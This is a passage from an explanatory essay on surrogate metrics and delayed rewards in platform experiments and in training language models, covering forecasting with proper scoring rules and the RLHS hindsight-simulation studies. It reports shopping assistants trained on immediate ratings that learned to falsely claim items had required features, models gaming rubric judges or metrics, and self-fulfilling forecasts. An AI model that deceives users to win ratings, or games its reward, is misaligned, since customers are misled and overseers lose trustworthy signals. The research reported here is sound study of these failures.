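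Platforms do check some effects later. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports how participants at an earlier workshop described the process. Teams decide after a week or two whether to launch a feature. Over the next six to twelve months, they may compare ordinary users with a holdout group that gets none of the team's new features. This comparison measures the combined effect of all the team's launches, so it doesn't show which one was a mistake. According to Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement*, individual teams also often have targets for short-run engagement, which gives them a reason to launch whatever raises it.

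### Netflix's 200 tests

The best evidence that short tests usually suffice comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, examined 1,098 versions of the company's personalisation algorithms. They compared each version's measured effect over 63 days with a prediction from the first 14. The prediction was a simple surrogate index that used only early values of the outcome itself:

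predicted 63-day average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

Here Yₜ is a user's value on day t for the daily outcome the test measures, and the β terms are weights fitted on earlier data.

Each method classified every version as significantly better than the current algorithm, significantly worse, or not significantly different. The two methods agreed on about 95 percent of versions, but always answering "no significant difference" would have matched the 63-day result about 79 percent of the time. The 95 percent figure also seems slightly too high. By the index, 86.5 percent of versions made no significant difference, about 7.5 points more than by the 63-day method, so the two methods must have disagreed on at least that share of versions.

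Seventy-nine percent of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the index's prediction were also significantly better over 63 days. The index never picked out a version that turned out significantly worse. Its main fault was that it missed 35 percent of the versions that were significantly better over 63 days.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this tradeoff is worthwhile. To find as many improvements as before, Netflix would need about 1.5 times as many tests (1/0.65), and two-week tests would let it run up to four times as many. If it used all that capacity and the extra ideas were as good as the original ones, it would find 2.6 times as many improvements. They concede that Netflix probably couldn't use all of it well. Even so, at full capacity the extra tests would need to be only about 18 percent as productive as the original ones for Netflix to find as many improvements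 as before.

This depends on 63 days being long enough. The first 14 days make up 22 percent of the 63-day average, so the index already contains part of the outcome it predicts. The average can also hide a reversal that has already begun. Suppose a change increases viewing by ten minutes a day for two weeks, then reduces it by two minutes a day. By day 63, each user has gained 140 minutes and lost 98, so the change still looks good. The total turns negative after day 84, when the test is over.

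Other companies' experience also suggests that early results usually have the same sign as the long-term effects. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find an experiment in which a significant effect had later become significant in the opposite direction. Most of the workshop participants didn't consider reversals a common problem either.

### When the sign reverses

They did name some exceptions. Games can raise revenue by pressing players to spend, then lose it when the players leave. Price tests can mislead when customers book far in advance. The best-documented reversals involve the quality of what a platform shows people:

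| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals from a random group's ranking | After 1 month, higher activity, with about 0.4% more posts and other items seen | After 2 years, lower activity |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After 3 weeks, watch time down 0.5% | After 3 months, watch time higher than in a holdout group |
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | At first, less time spent | After 1 year, more time spent |
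| Bing made its search results worse | For 3 days, more sessions per user | After almost 2 weeks, significantly fewer sessions per user |

In the first Facebook experiment, the minimal integrity holdout, most of the effect came from removing the signals that pushed down clickbait and "ad farms". Cunningham and colleagues take the Facebook results from an internal document and a book by Jeff Horwitz, and the YouTube results from an executive quoted in another book. They give no margins of error for either, so it is hard to tell how reliable these two reversals are.

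The Bing experiment is much better documented. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a 47-day test on 2.2 million users in early 2011, in which about half of them got an older, worse ranking algorithm. For these users, a search for "yahoo email" returned Yahoo's home page first, followed by an eHow article and a Wikipedia page.

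From the first day, people with the worse results searched more within each session, averaging 3.66 different queries compared with 3.57 in the control group. They were rephrasing searches that had failed. If Microsoft had counted searches as a sign of a good product, it would have preferred the worse algorithm. Over the following weeks, the people with worse results came back less often. About 5,000 users in each group first made one of roughly 450 badly affected searches after the third week. Among them, daily sessions fell by about 5 percent in the first few days and by 20 percent at the worst point.

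However, Song and colleagues also measured the success rate of searches, counting a search as successful if the user clicked a result and stayed on the page for more than 30 seconds. This rate fell as soon as the results got worse. A platform can therefore avoid some reversals by choosing a better early measure instead of waiting longer.

That is harder for a social media feed, which has no obvious equivalent of a successful search. Many participants in the earlier workshop had found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to be lower in quality. If so, the errors in short tests don't cancel out. A hundred changes that each gain a few clicks but slightly lower quality may all pass their tests and still drive people away.

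Nobody knows how common reversals are. Sigerson and colleagues think they are overrepresented in the published literature because they make interesting stories. But they note that systematic evidence is scarce, and that teams usually end a test early if its effect is very large in either direction. If YouTube had dropped its demotion of tabloid-style videos after three weeks of lower watch time, nobody would have observed the reversal.

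### What Pandora's records would have shown

An early effect can have the right sign but differ greatly in size from the long-term effect. Adding badges to Pinterest's app raised the number of daily users by 7 percent at first, but the effect later shrank to 2.5 percent. At the music service Pandora, an effect grew over time.

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses an experiment on almost 35 million Pandora listeners between June 2014 and April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned some of them to nine groups, which heard averages of 2.7 to 5.0 ads an hour, and kept them there for 21 months. People listened less when they heard more ads, but the full effect took 12 to 15 months to develop. A test of a month or two could have underestimated it by a factor of three, so even a benchmark as long as Netflix's would have missed most of it. *Personalizing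 Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2024) describes a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users, in which listening also took over a year to settle, while subscriptions settled in less than six months.

Goli and colleagues then asked whether Pandora could have learned the same things from its ordinary records. They took the 18 million listeners in the control group, whose ads nobody had altered, and applied standard statistical methods to the natural differences between them:

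| Method | Effect of one more ad per hour on listening | Effect on the share who subscribe |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | −2.1% | +0.145 points |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% | −0.097 points |
| Adjusted for age, postcode and earlier behaviour | −6.3% | −0.145 points |

More advertising persuaded some people to pay for the version without ads, but the estimate from the records was that it reduced subscriptions. Adjusting for differences between listeners made both estimates worse. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person can hear an ad, for example to three times a day. People who listen for many hours use up the ads available to them and then hear fewer per hour. In the records, this looks as if light advertising increased listening.

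A surrogate index fitted on ordinary records can be confounded in a similar way, as with the streaming customers who had more free time, although this study didn't test one. Pandora's results suggest that adding more background variables may not fix this, and that without an experiment, analysts can't tell whether the added variables reduced the bias or increased it.

A biased index can still lead to good decisions. Two organisations at the workshop reported that launch decisions based on such an index mostly agreed with decisions based on long-run outcomes, much as they did at Netflix. But platforms often can't tell when an index has stopped working. In *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, Chen (2026) used data from a retailer's email experiment on 64,000 customers to predict purchases from website visits. The index was off by about 25 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained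 the true effect only 7 percent of the time. A statistical check designed to detect the problem detected it in only 11 percent of trials.

People usually join a test over several weeks, so some outcomes arrive before others. Chen recommends a method called PPI++, which measures the prediction's errors on customers whose outcomes have arrived and uses those errors to correct the overall estimate. The method works well when the outcome is a purchase within two weeks, but it doesn't help a platform that must decide in March about an effect it can first observe in December.

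### Too few long experiments

Platforms can avoid much of the confounding by fitting the index on the early and late effects of past randomised experiments instead. Sigerson and colleagues recommend this where possible, but many organisations have run too few long experiments to do it. An index that combines ten early measures needs at least ten suitable experiments and, in practice, many more.

At least seven platforms have tested single features for three months or more, and *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* analyses a nine-year experiment in which Meta showed no ads in the feeds of a random group of Facebook users. But platforms tend to reserve long experiments for their most important changes, so an index fitted on those experiments may not suit ordinary changes.

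Chance can also create a false link between early and late effects. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, it will have higher engagement in both the first week and the sixth month, even if the change did nothing. When true effects are small, these chance differences can outweigh them. Analysts can shuffle users between groups at random, which removes any real effect, and still find a strong link. One remedy is to split each experiment's users into two random halves, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

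The food delivery company DoorDash has an unusually large collection of past experiments. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, used 196 of them to predict effects on day 55 from the first 20 days. They found that the effects of changes followed a different pattern over time from the outcomes themselves, so an index trained on customers' normal behaviour would misjudge how an effect develops. Their method instead finds past experiments with similar early effects and bases its predictions on their later effects. It needs a large stock of completed experiments, and it can only help with a new change if they include something similar.

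### A notification every seven days

One workshop participant gave an example of how a reliable surrogate can fail when people start to aim at it. Suppose a platform has run many experiments that improved its feed. In each one, more people opened the app on day 7, and about half of that gain remained on day 60. The platform starts judging new changes only by how many people open the app on day 7, and expects half of any gain to last.

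A team now tries sending all users a notification every seven days. On day 7, 46 percent of users open the app instead of the usual 40 percent, so the platform expects a gain of 3 percentage points on day 60. But day 60 falls between the notifications on days 56 and 63, and the app itself is no better than before. If the notifications have annoyed some people into leaving, the true figure for day 60 might be 39 percent, a loss of 1 point.

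Random assignment doesn't prevent the mistake of assuming that every way of raising the day-7 figure has the same later effect. The notifications did cause more people to open the app on day 7, and the better feeds in the earlier experiments did bring people back on day 60. Checking this assumption against old experiments wouldn't help, because none of them used weekly notifications. Waiting longer might not help either. Another notification would go out on day 63, so if the platform measured then instead of on day 60, the gain would seem to have lasted.

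Participants generally agreed that an index works only for changes similar to those used to build it. A platform that followed this rule strictly wouldn't have used an index built from feed experiments to judge changes to notifications.

### When a trained model does the searching

A product team that proposes weekly notifications understands its own plan, and a colleague may notice that the notifications would go out on the day of measurement. Workshop participants wanted simple surrogates partly to allow this kind of scrutiny, since they could then explain why a surrogate had changed. They also thought they should adjust an estimate when they knew that a new experiment differed from earlier ones.

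Trained models already make many of these choices. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* describes a model that predicts, among other things, how likely someone is to turn off push notifications. A model that learns which notifications raise day-7 engagement could arrive at a weekly schedule without explicitly proposing one, by sending slightly more notifications on the days when this was rewarded. Its developers would see only a large set of individual decisions.

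A model can also try far more options. Suppose one in every 1,000 notification policies exploits the day of measurement, and these policies score higher on the surrogate than any genuine improvement. A team that tests 20 policies has about a 2 percent chance of including one. A model that searches 10,000 will find about ten and choose one of them. The surrogate is equally accurate for the remaining policies in both cases. Netflix's 200 tests compared about five versions each, so their good record is weak evidence of how the same index would perform in a search this large.

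Harry Shum, who led research and development at Bing, introduced Craswell and Radlinski's post *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing*. He wrote that once machine learning systems are powerful enough, the choice of surrogate measure strongly influences what they produce. Yan writes in *Push Notifications* that Twitter found most recommendation systems optimize too heavily for immediate responses, at the expense of long-term satisfaction.

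Training a model on a better target can help. Instagram used to choose notifications by how likely people were to click on them, which favoured people who would have opened the app anyway. It then trained a model to estimate how much difference each notification would make. Meta (2022) reported that Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications as a result, with no fall in engagement. But this model would still favour the weekly schedule if its developers measured that difference only on day 7.

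Platforms also need to check a model against a measure it wasn't trained to raise. If a model learns to increase day-7 engagement, it will pass a one-week test of day-7 engagement whether it has improved the product or exploited the measure. Platforms could detect the problem by comparing total use with that of a holdout group over six to twelve months, but everyone outside the group would get the notifications in the meantime.

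## Language models trained on forecasts of real events

Developers can reward a language model's forecasts based on actual outcomes, whereas online platforms judge changes by early engagement because they can't wait six months to see who still uses the app. If a model gives a 70 percent chance on Monday that rail workers will strike by Friday, its developers can score that forecast on Friday. Some developers wait for the outcome, while others train the model on past events it doesn't know about.

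### Scores that favour honest probabilities

Let p be the forecast probability and o the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (p − o)², and lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. If the true chance of the event is q, the average score is

average Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term comes from chance, so the forecaster can't change it. The first term is zero only if p equals q, so a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

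Some sensible-looking scores reward forecasters for overstating their confidence. Suppose a developer penalises the absolute difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event with a 70 percent chance, a forecaster who honestly answers 70 percent has an average penalty of 0.42, but one who answers 100 percent has an average penalty of only 0.30. A model trained on that score would learn to claim certainty.

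The log score is also proper. It is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, so a perfect forecast gets 0 and all others get a negative number. It penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event doesn't happen, raising the forecast from 99 to 99.9 percent worsens the Brier score only from 0.98 to 0.998, while the log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9. Developers usually cap extreme forecasts or penalties so that one miss can't dominate training.

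### How little one outcome reveals

A proper score favours the better forecaster only on average. Suppose two forecasters give 70 and 60 percent for events whose true chance is 70 percent:

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the 70% forecaster | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Brier score of the 60% forecaster | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Lead of the 70% forecaster | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.01 |

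The worse forecaster gets the better score on 30 percent of questions. The two possible leads are 0.20 apart, so the variance of the lead is 0.20² × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.0084. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average lead is √(0.0084/n). The true lead of 0.01 equals two standard errors when

n = 4 × 0.0084 / 0.01² = 336

Even with 336 questions, the observed lead has only about an even chance of reaching two standard errors. An 80 percent chance of a significant result requires about 660 questions. Distinguishing a 70 percent forecaster from a 69 percent forecaster at two standard errors requires 33,600.

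Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much this noise hurts training. Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage chance, and trained three copies of a small language model on them. The first copy earned more reward the closer its estimate was to the correct answer. The second earned more reward the closer its estimate was to a target of either 0 or 100, drawn at random with the correct answer as the percentage chance of drawing 100. The third earned rewards only for writing its estimate in the right format.

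After 512 problems, the version trained on true answers was exactly right about 75 percent of the time, and the format-only version about 67.5 percent. The coin-toss version averaged about 65 percent over several runs. Levy concluded that the noise usually did harm, but the gap between the format-only and coin-toss versions is only about one standard deviation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that the model learned almost nothing from 512 random outcomes. When Levy trained models on real questions that had already resolved, they ended up answering 50 percent to every question.

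GRPO may have caused part of the trouble. The standard version subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance, and half the model's forecasts are 5 percent and half are 15 percent. If the event doesn't happen, the lower forecast is better by 0.02 on the Brier score. If it does, the higher one is better by 0.18. The first case is nine times as common, so the two forecasts do equally well on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size. The 5 percent forecast then earns more reward on average because it does better nine times out of ten, and the model learns to be overconfident.

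Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, proved that this division can distort the target for questions with any number of possible outcomes. In their experiments, it worsened the model's probabilities but had little effect on how often its top choice was right. Levy added a note in October 2026 saying that the division weakens the thesis's results on outcome-based training.

### Past events with the answers hidden

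*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) had more success with resolved events. Its system uses news articles published by a cutoff date to generate yes-or-no questions about what will happen next. The model being trained sees only information available by that date. A second language model, which the training doesn't change, reads later news and decides whether each event happened. The system discards questions that this second model can't answer with high confidence.

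The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 such questions with cutoffs between July 2024 and January 2025. For each question, the model reasoned its way to a probability four separate times. Training then compared each forecast's log score with the average of the four, without dividing by the standard deviation. For forecasts of 50, 60, 70 and 90 percent, the relative rewards would be:

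| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.28 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| 60% | −0.09 | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| 70% | +0.06 | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| 90% | +0.31 | −1.02 | −0.09 |

One of the extreme forecasts earns the largest reward after any single event, so the 70 percent forecast earns the most only when rewards are added up over many questions.

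Training used batches of 32 questions, so one pass through the data took 160 updates. If each update had waited three weeks for its outcomes before the next one began, the pass would have taken more than nine years.

Turtel and colleagues tested the model on 500 later questions from the same system and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. They also measured calibration error by sorting forecasts into ten ranges and comparing the average forecast in each with how often the events happened.

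| Test | Model | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Before training | 0.247 | −0.721 | 0.218 |
| Metaculus | After training | 0.179 | −0.574 | 0.104 |
| Generated questions | Before training | 0.243 | −0.717 | 0.173 |
| Generated questions | After training | 0.198 | −0.598 | 0.060 |

The trained model also beat an untrained model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, which had a Brier score of 0.211 on the Metaculus questions.

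However, the original model started out worse than a forecaster who knew nothing and always answered 50 percent, which gives a log score of −0.693. It could have improved a good deal just by making less confident forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing this kind of training with a simple correction applied to the finished forecasts, because training may otherwise be credited with fixing a fault that the correction could fix more easily. Turtel and colleagues found that taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model helped little, but they didn't test such a correction.

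All four researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, and the paper links to the company's platform for generating this kind of data. They therefore have a commercial interest in showing that the method works. They have published the training data and the model, so others can check the results.

The greater worry with past events is that the answers may leak to the model. Information from after the cutoff can slip into the articles, for instance if a publisher updates a story but keeps its original date. The model may also have read about the event during its original training. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how both problems undermined 2024 studies that had reported forecasts almost as good as those of the best human experts.

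Turtel and colleagues excluded articles with missing or unclear dates, and they state that every training event resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its original training data ends. But Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, after the training events had resolved, so this safeguard works only if the cutoff date is accurate. The model's poor scores before forecasting training suggest that it remembered few of the answers. Ye and colleagues took the safer approach of using only forecast dates after the public release of their model, GLM-4.5-Air.

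They also let the model search for its own evidence in a dated news archive and forecast the same event on several dates. This gave them 3,965 forecasting tasks from 1,028 events. Training on several dates worked better than training on one, even though four forecasts of one election share a single outcome and so contain much less information than forecasts of four different elections. On 230 later events, the model's top choice was right on 50.5 percent of questions, up from 41.6 percent. The researchers also gave evidence collected by one version of the model to another, and found that training had improved both the search for evidence and the probabilities the model drew from it.

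The supply of usable past events is limited. Each new model has a later knowledge cutoff, so developers must discard questions whose answers it may already know. Lee and colleagues point out that the remaining questions come from a short period and may reflect its peculiarities. For example, a model trained to forecast economic figures from a boom may do badly in a recession.

### Questions that resolve the next day

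In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that waits for real outcomes. It collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether Dallas will have a high of 84 to 85°F on a given day. About 2,047 questions a day remain after filtering, and the system selects 500 of them, balancing the subjects and avoiding near-duplicates.

At eight in the evening, the model receives the day's questions and makes four attempts at each. In each attempt, it must search the web at least once before giving a probability. The system saves the whole attempt, including the searches, their results and the forecast, and leaves the reward blank. The following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, fills in the negative Brier score as the reward, and updates the model from the saved attempts.

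Outcomes often arrived late even for these questions. Over five days, the system couldn't find an answer to 36 percent of questions at the scheduled time, usually because a website hadn't published it yet. Han and colleagues discarded those questions. Waiting one more evening would have reduced the share to 20 percent. If the 36 percent figure held throughout the experiment, the model learned from about 320 questions a day, or roughly 2,600 over eight days of training.

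The researchers trained three small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved a copy of each after every day, and tested all the copies on the same new set of questions. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days, while Brier scores and calibration errors generally fell. In a separate four-day experiment, the smallest model also tended to perform better with more questions per day.

The models can't see the answers, because the events haven't happened yet. But they can find betting odds and prediction-market prices in their searches, so they may have partly learned to look up other people's forecasts. The smallest model also had trouble following instructions before training, and it scored zero on a separate test with other question formats, mostly because it didn't give its answers in the required form. Some of its improvement on that test may have little to do with predicting events.

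FutureWorld shows that a developer can store attempts and reward them a day later, but Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work. Discarding late answers also biases training towards sources that publish quickly.

### Market prices and marks for reasoning

Some developers go back to proxies to avoid both the wait and the noise. One proxy is the price on a prediction market, where people bet on events. If a share that pays $1 when an event happens costs 70 cents, the price implies a chance of about 70 percent.

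After disappointing results with resolved questions, Levy rewarded models for matching the prices of the 512 busiest markets on Polymarket, a betting website. The trained models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, matched the prices better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that read the same news summaries. This comparison measured only agreement with the market and didn't test whether the trained models predicted events better.

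Xu and colleagues describe the choice between outcomes and market prices as a trade-off between variance and bias. If an event has a 70 percent chance, a single outcome, counted as 0 or 100 percent, is either 30 or 70 points from the true probability, with a typical error of about 46 points. A market price that is always 5 points too high for such events is still more accurate than the average of a few outcomes, but averaging more than about 84 independent outcomes brings their typical error below 5 points. Lee and colleagues accordingly suggest using prices for rare kinds of events and outcomes for common ones. They add that a model trained only on prices would struggle to beat the market. They also describe an earlier system that combined prices and outcomes. If the market gave an event a 60 percent chance and it happened, the system counted any forecast between 60 and 75 percent as correct.

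Most questions have no market, so other developers reward the reasoning instead. Echo, a forecasting system from the company UniPat AI, forecasts live events but trains on a rubric, a list of criteria for good work. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, November 2026) gives two reasons for training on a rubric. Outcomes often take weeks or months to arrive, and flawed reasoning can lead to a correct forecast by luck.

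Their rubric covers how the model searches for information, treats evidence, draws inferences, assigns probabilities and keeps notes. Another language model, which is not given the outcome, scores each stage of an attempt on these points. A stage that contains a serious error, such as an invented fact, gets −1 regardless of its other scores.

Chai and colleagues tested several versions of a 35-billion-parameter model on 126 Polymarket questions:

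| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.221 |
| With a tool for summarising evidence and clearing its memory | 0.193 |
| After also learning from examples of the tool in use | 0.162 |
| After rubric training with GRPO | 0.160 |
| After rubric training with PPO | 0.147 |
| Market price | 0.134 |

Most of the improvement came before the rubric training began. The final gain of 0.015 with PPO could be luck, given how many questions it takes to detect a lead of 0.01. The rubric's effect looks clearer on ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, where PPO improved the score from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 questions. However, with the same rubric and PPO but no summarising tool, the model did worse on the Polymarket questions than it did with no training.

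Chai and colleagues also prove that rubric marks can reduce the noise in training updates without changing their average direction. The proof assumes that the marks are calibrated, meaning that the mark for each stage equals the average final reward that would follow from that point. A rubric that met this condition would work like an accurate value function. But the researchers chose the criteria themselves, and training used no outcomes that could have corrected the marks.

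One of their findings raises a doubt about this assumption. They examined 150 attempts at 30 questions and found that predictions were right about as often in attempts with reasoning errors as in attempts without them. They take this as evidence that outcomes can't be used to detect bad reasoning. It could equally mean that avoiding those errors barely improves accuracy, although 30 questions are too few to tell.

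A rubric mark is a kind of approval reward because it depends on what a judge thinks of the work at the time. A model could raise its mark by writing reasoning that seems careful to the judge, even if its forecasts don't improve. Real outcomes don't depend on a judge's opinion, but Lee and colleagues warn that if a model trains on the same questions for too long, its forecasts drift towards 0 and 100 percent, because each question had only one result. Developers who train on a rubric can at least test the finished model against real outcomes, as Chai and colleagues did, and a few hundred resolved questions are enough to detect a large failure.

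### Why forecasting is easier than advice

Forecasting suits delayed rewards unusually well because a forecast normally has no effect on the event. Once developers know the outcome, they can score all four of the model's forecasts, and any other forecast it might have made. They can also use events from before the training began. By contrast, if the small-business adviser writes four plans for a client, the client can follow only one, and nobody finds out how the other three would have turned out.

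Questions are also plentiful. FutureWorld collects about 320 usable outcomes a day, so in a month it gets about as many as the adviser gets from a year's clients. The outcomes aren't fully independent, because many depend on the same weather or the same markets. When Han and colleagues tested six leading models over four days, all six did much worse on the third day, probably because the mix of questions had changed. But FutureWorld's questions cover far more separate events than the adviser's outcomes do, since those come from 10,000 businesses in the same economy.

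Even in forecasting, it takes some work to write questions that have clear answers. Under the rules for one Polymarket question about whether Israel or Iran would break their 2025 ceasefire, intercepted missiles, artillery fire, cyberattacks and attacks by allied groups do not count as violations. With such rules, people who disagree about the conflict can still agree on the answer. It is much harder to write rules for judging whether a piece of career advice turned out well.

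These advantages shrink if people act on the forecasts, because a proper scoring rule favours honest forecasts only when they don't affect the outcome. Lee and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both list this feedback among the field's open problems. Suppose a bank has a 10 percent chance of failing, and a widely trusted model forecasts 10 percent. Its average Brier score is 0.09. If the model instead forecasts 95 percent, customers may rush to withdraw their money and may raise the true chance to 95 percent. The average score then improves to about 0.05.

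A model that forecasts well won't necessarily give good advice, because advice is supposed to change the outcome. A model trained on the adviser's records might predict each client's profit very well but, because of confounding, still fail to identify which advice helped. To find out, the company would have to give similar clients different advice and wait for the results, or find a way to simulate them.

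## Simulated outcomes in place of real ones: the RLHS experiments

A simulator can produce a result within minutes for every plan the small-business adviser might suggest, including those the client never follows. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used simulated results to train AI assistants in *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In ordinary RLHF, people rate advice as soon as they get it. RLHS has the person, or a model in their place, decide what to do and see a simulated result of that decision before giving a rating. An earlier workshop version of *RLHS* argued that simply delaying people's feedback would help against flattery and deception, and simulation offers similar hindsight without the wait.

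### Foresight value and hindsight value

Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. The rater may see the whole conversation and still be wrong about what will follow, whereas in the software example of Lang and colleagues, the user couldn't see part of what the assistant had done.

Let s stand for the facts that decide how a choice turns out, such as the features of each television in a shop, and let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the average benefit to the customer if the facts are s and they act on z. An immediate rating reflects the foresight value:

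foresight value = Σₛ b(s | z) · U(s, z)

Here b(s | z) is the probability that the customer gives to s after the conversation. The hindsight value uses a simulator's probabilities, w(s), instead:

hindsight value = Σₛ w(s) · U(s, z)

The conversation still affects U(s, z) because it influences what the customer buys, but it doesn't affect w(s) as long as it is never part of the simulator's input. If the simulator is a language model, developers can leave the conversation out of its prompt.

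In the shopping experiments, Liang and colleagues scored the customer's benefit, or utility, as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the item lacks the feature the customer needs
- (lowest price of any suitable item) / (price paid) if the item has the feature

In one RLHS scenario, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants to pay as little as possible. Option B costs $1,010, but its resolution isn't specified. Option C costs $1,438 and has 8K. Suppose the customer first thinks B has a 50 percent chance of having 8K, and would raise this to 95 percent if the assistant said it did. The simulator gives B a 20 percent chance of having 8K.

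| What the assistant does | What the customer buys | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that B's resolution is unknown | C | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Claims that B has 8K | B | 0.90 | −0.60 |

The false claim gets a higher reward if the customer rates the advice immediately, because they think they have found a bargain. The reward is much lower if they rate it with hindsight, and a more convincing lie wouldn't raise it, because the simulator gives B the same 20 percent chance whatever the assistant says.

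The assistant trained on immediate ratings correctly listed options A and C as having 8K, but then recommended B as the cheapest television with 8K, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended C.

Liang and colleagues also prove that a rater's choices get closer to ideal ones as the simulation covers more of the future. After N steps, the unseen future can change the comparison between two results by at most a fraction γᴺ⁺¹ of the largest possible difference, where γ is the discount factor. With monthly steps and a discount factor of 0.99, this limit is still 88 percent after a year and takes about 25 years to fall to 5 percent. This is a worst case, since most of the effects of a loan or a new price may well show up in the first year. The proof doesn't account for errors in the simulation.

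### Shops, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on assistants that recommend products, restaurants and online courses. Every scenario had three options, each with a price and eight features, though some features were unspecified. The assistant could see all of this information, but the customer couldn't see the features, or in some scenarios the prices, and had to ask.

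The language model Llama-3.1-70B acted as customer, rater and simulator. It talked to the assistants of two competing stores, decided what to buy, and chose the store with the better service. With immediate feedback, it judged the service straight after the conversations. With "partial hindsight", it first learned whether the item it had bought met its requirement. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for each setting and used them to train two much smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Generating the data and training a model took only days.

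They trained some assistants with PPO and others with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. As training on immediate feedback continued, the shopping assistant's ratings rose and its customers' utility fell. These are the final results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1:

| Method | Feedback | Average rating | Average utility |
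|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A rating of 0.97 corresponds to 4.9 out of 5. Yet an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, since only those purchases score below zero, and would have done better to buy nothing. For the restaurant and course assistants too, ordinary RLHF raised immediate ratings but lowered utility, while RLHS raised utility.

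With immediate feedback, PPO did more damage than DPO. DPO learns from a fixed set of conversations, whereas PPO keeps generating new answers and reinforcing the ones with the highest predicted ratings. We would expect this result if a more thorough search for high ratings finds more ways to mislead the rater.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, examined what the assistants trained on immediate feedback had learned to say. For the cheapest item in each shopping scenario, the researchers varied the information the assistant had about the feature the customer wanted. When Llama-3-8B had no information about the feature, it claimed that the item had it 21 percent of the time before RLHF and 85 percent afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, it made the same claim 12 percent of the time before RLHF and 68 percent afterwards. The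 researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from its answers to multiple-choice questions. They concluded that training had weakened the model's commitment to reporting the truth more than it had confused the model about the facts.

Other evidence on RLHF is more mixed. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared chat models with their base models. In conversations about housing, the chat versions of two Llama models left the other party with more false beliefs, by 32 percent for the smaller model and 235 percent for the larger. In cooperative conversations, chat models were less deceptive than base models, by up to 70 percent on nutrition and 24 percent on charity. RLHF therefore doesn't always increase deception, and the shopping experiments may show an especially large effect because false claims helped the assistant so directly.

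### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use two versions of the Llama-3-8B shopping assistant, one trained on immediate ratings and the other with partial hindsight. Each person got one of ten scenarios and a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They could ask about the feature and the price, and the assistant's replies came from a set generated beforehand. Participants decided what to buy and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

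| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating with hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

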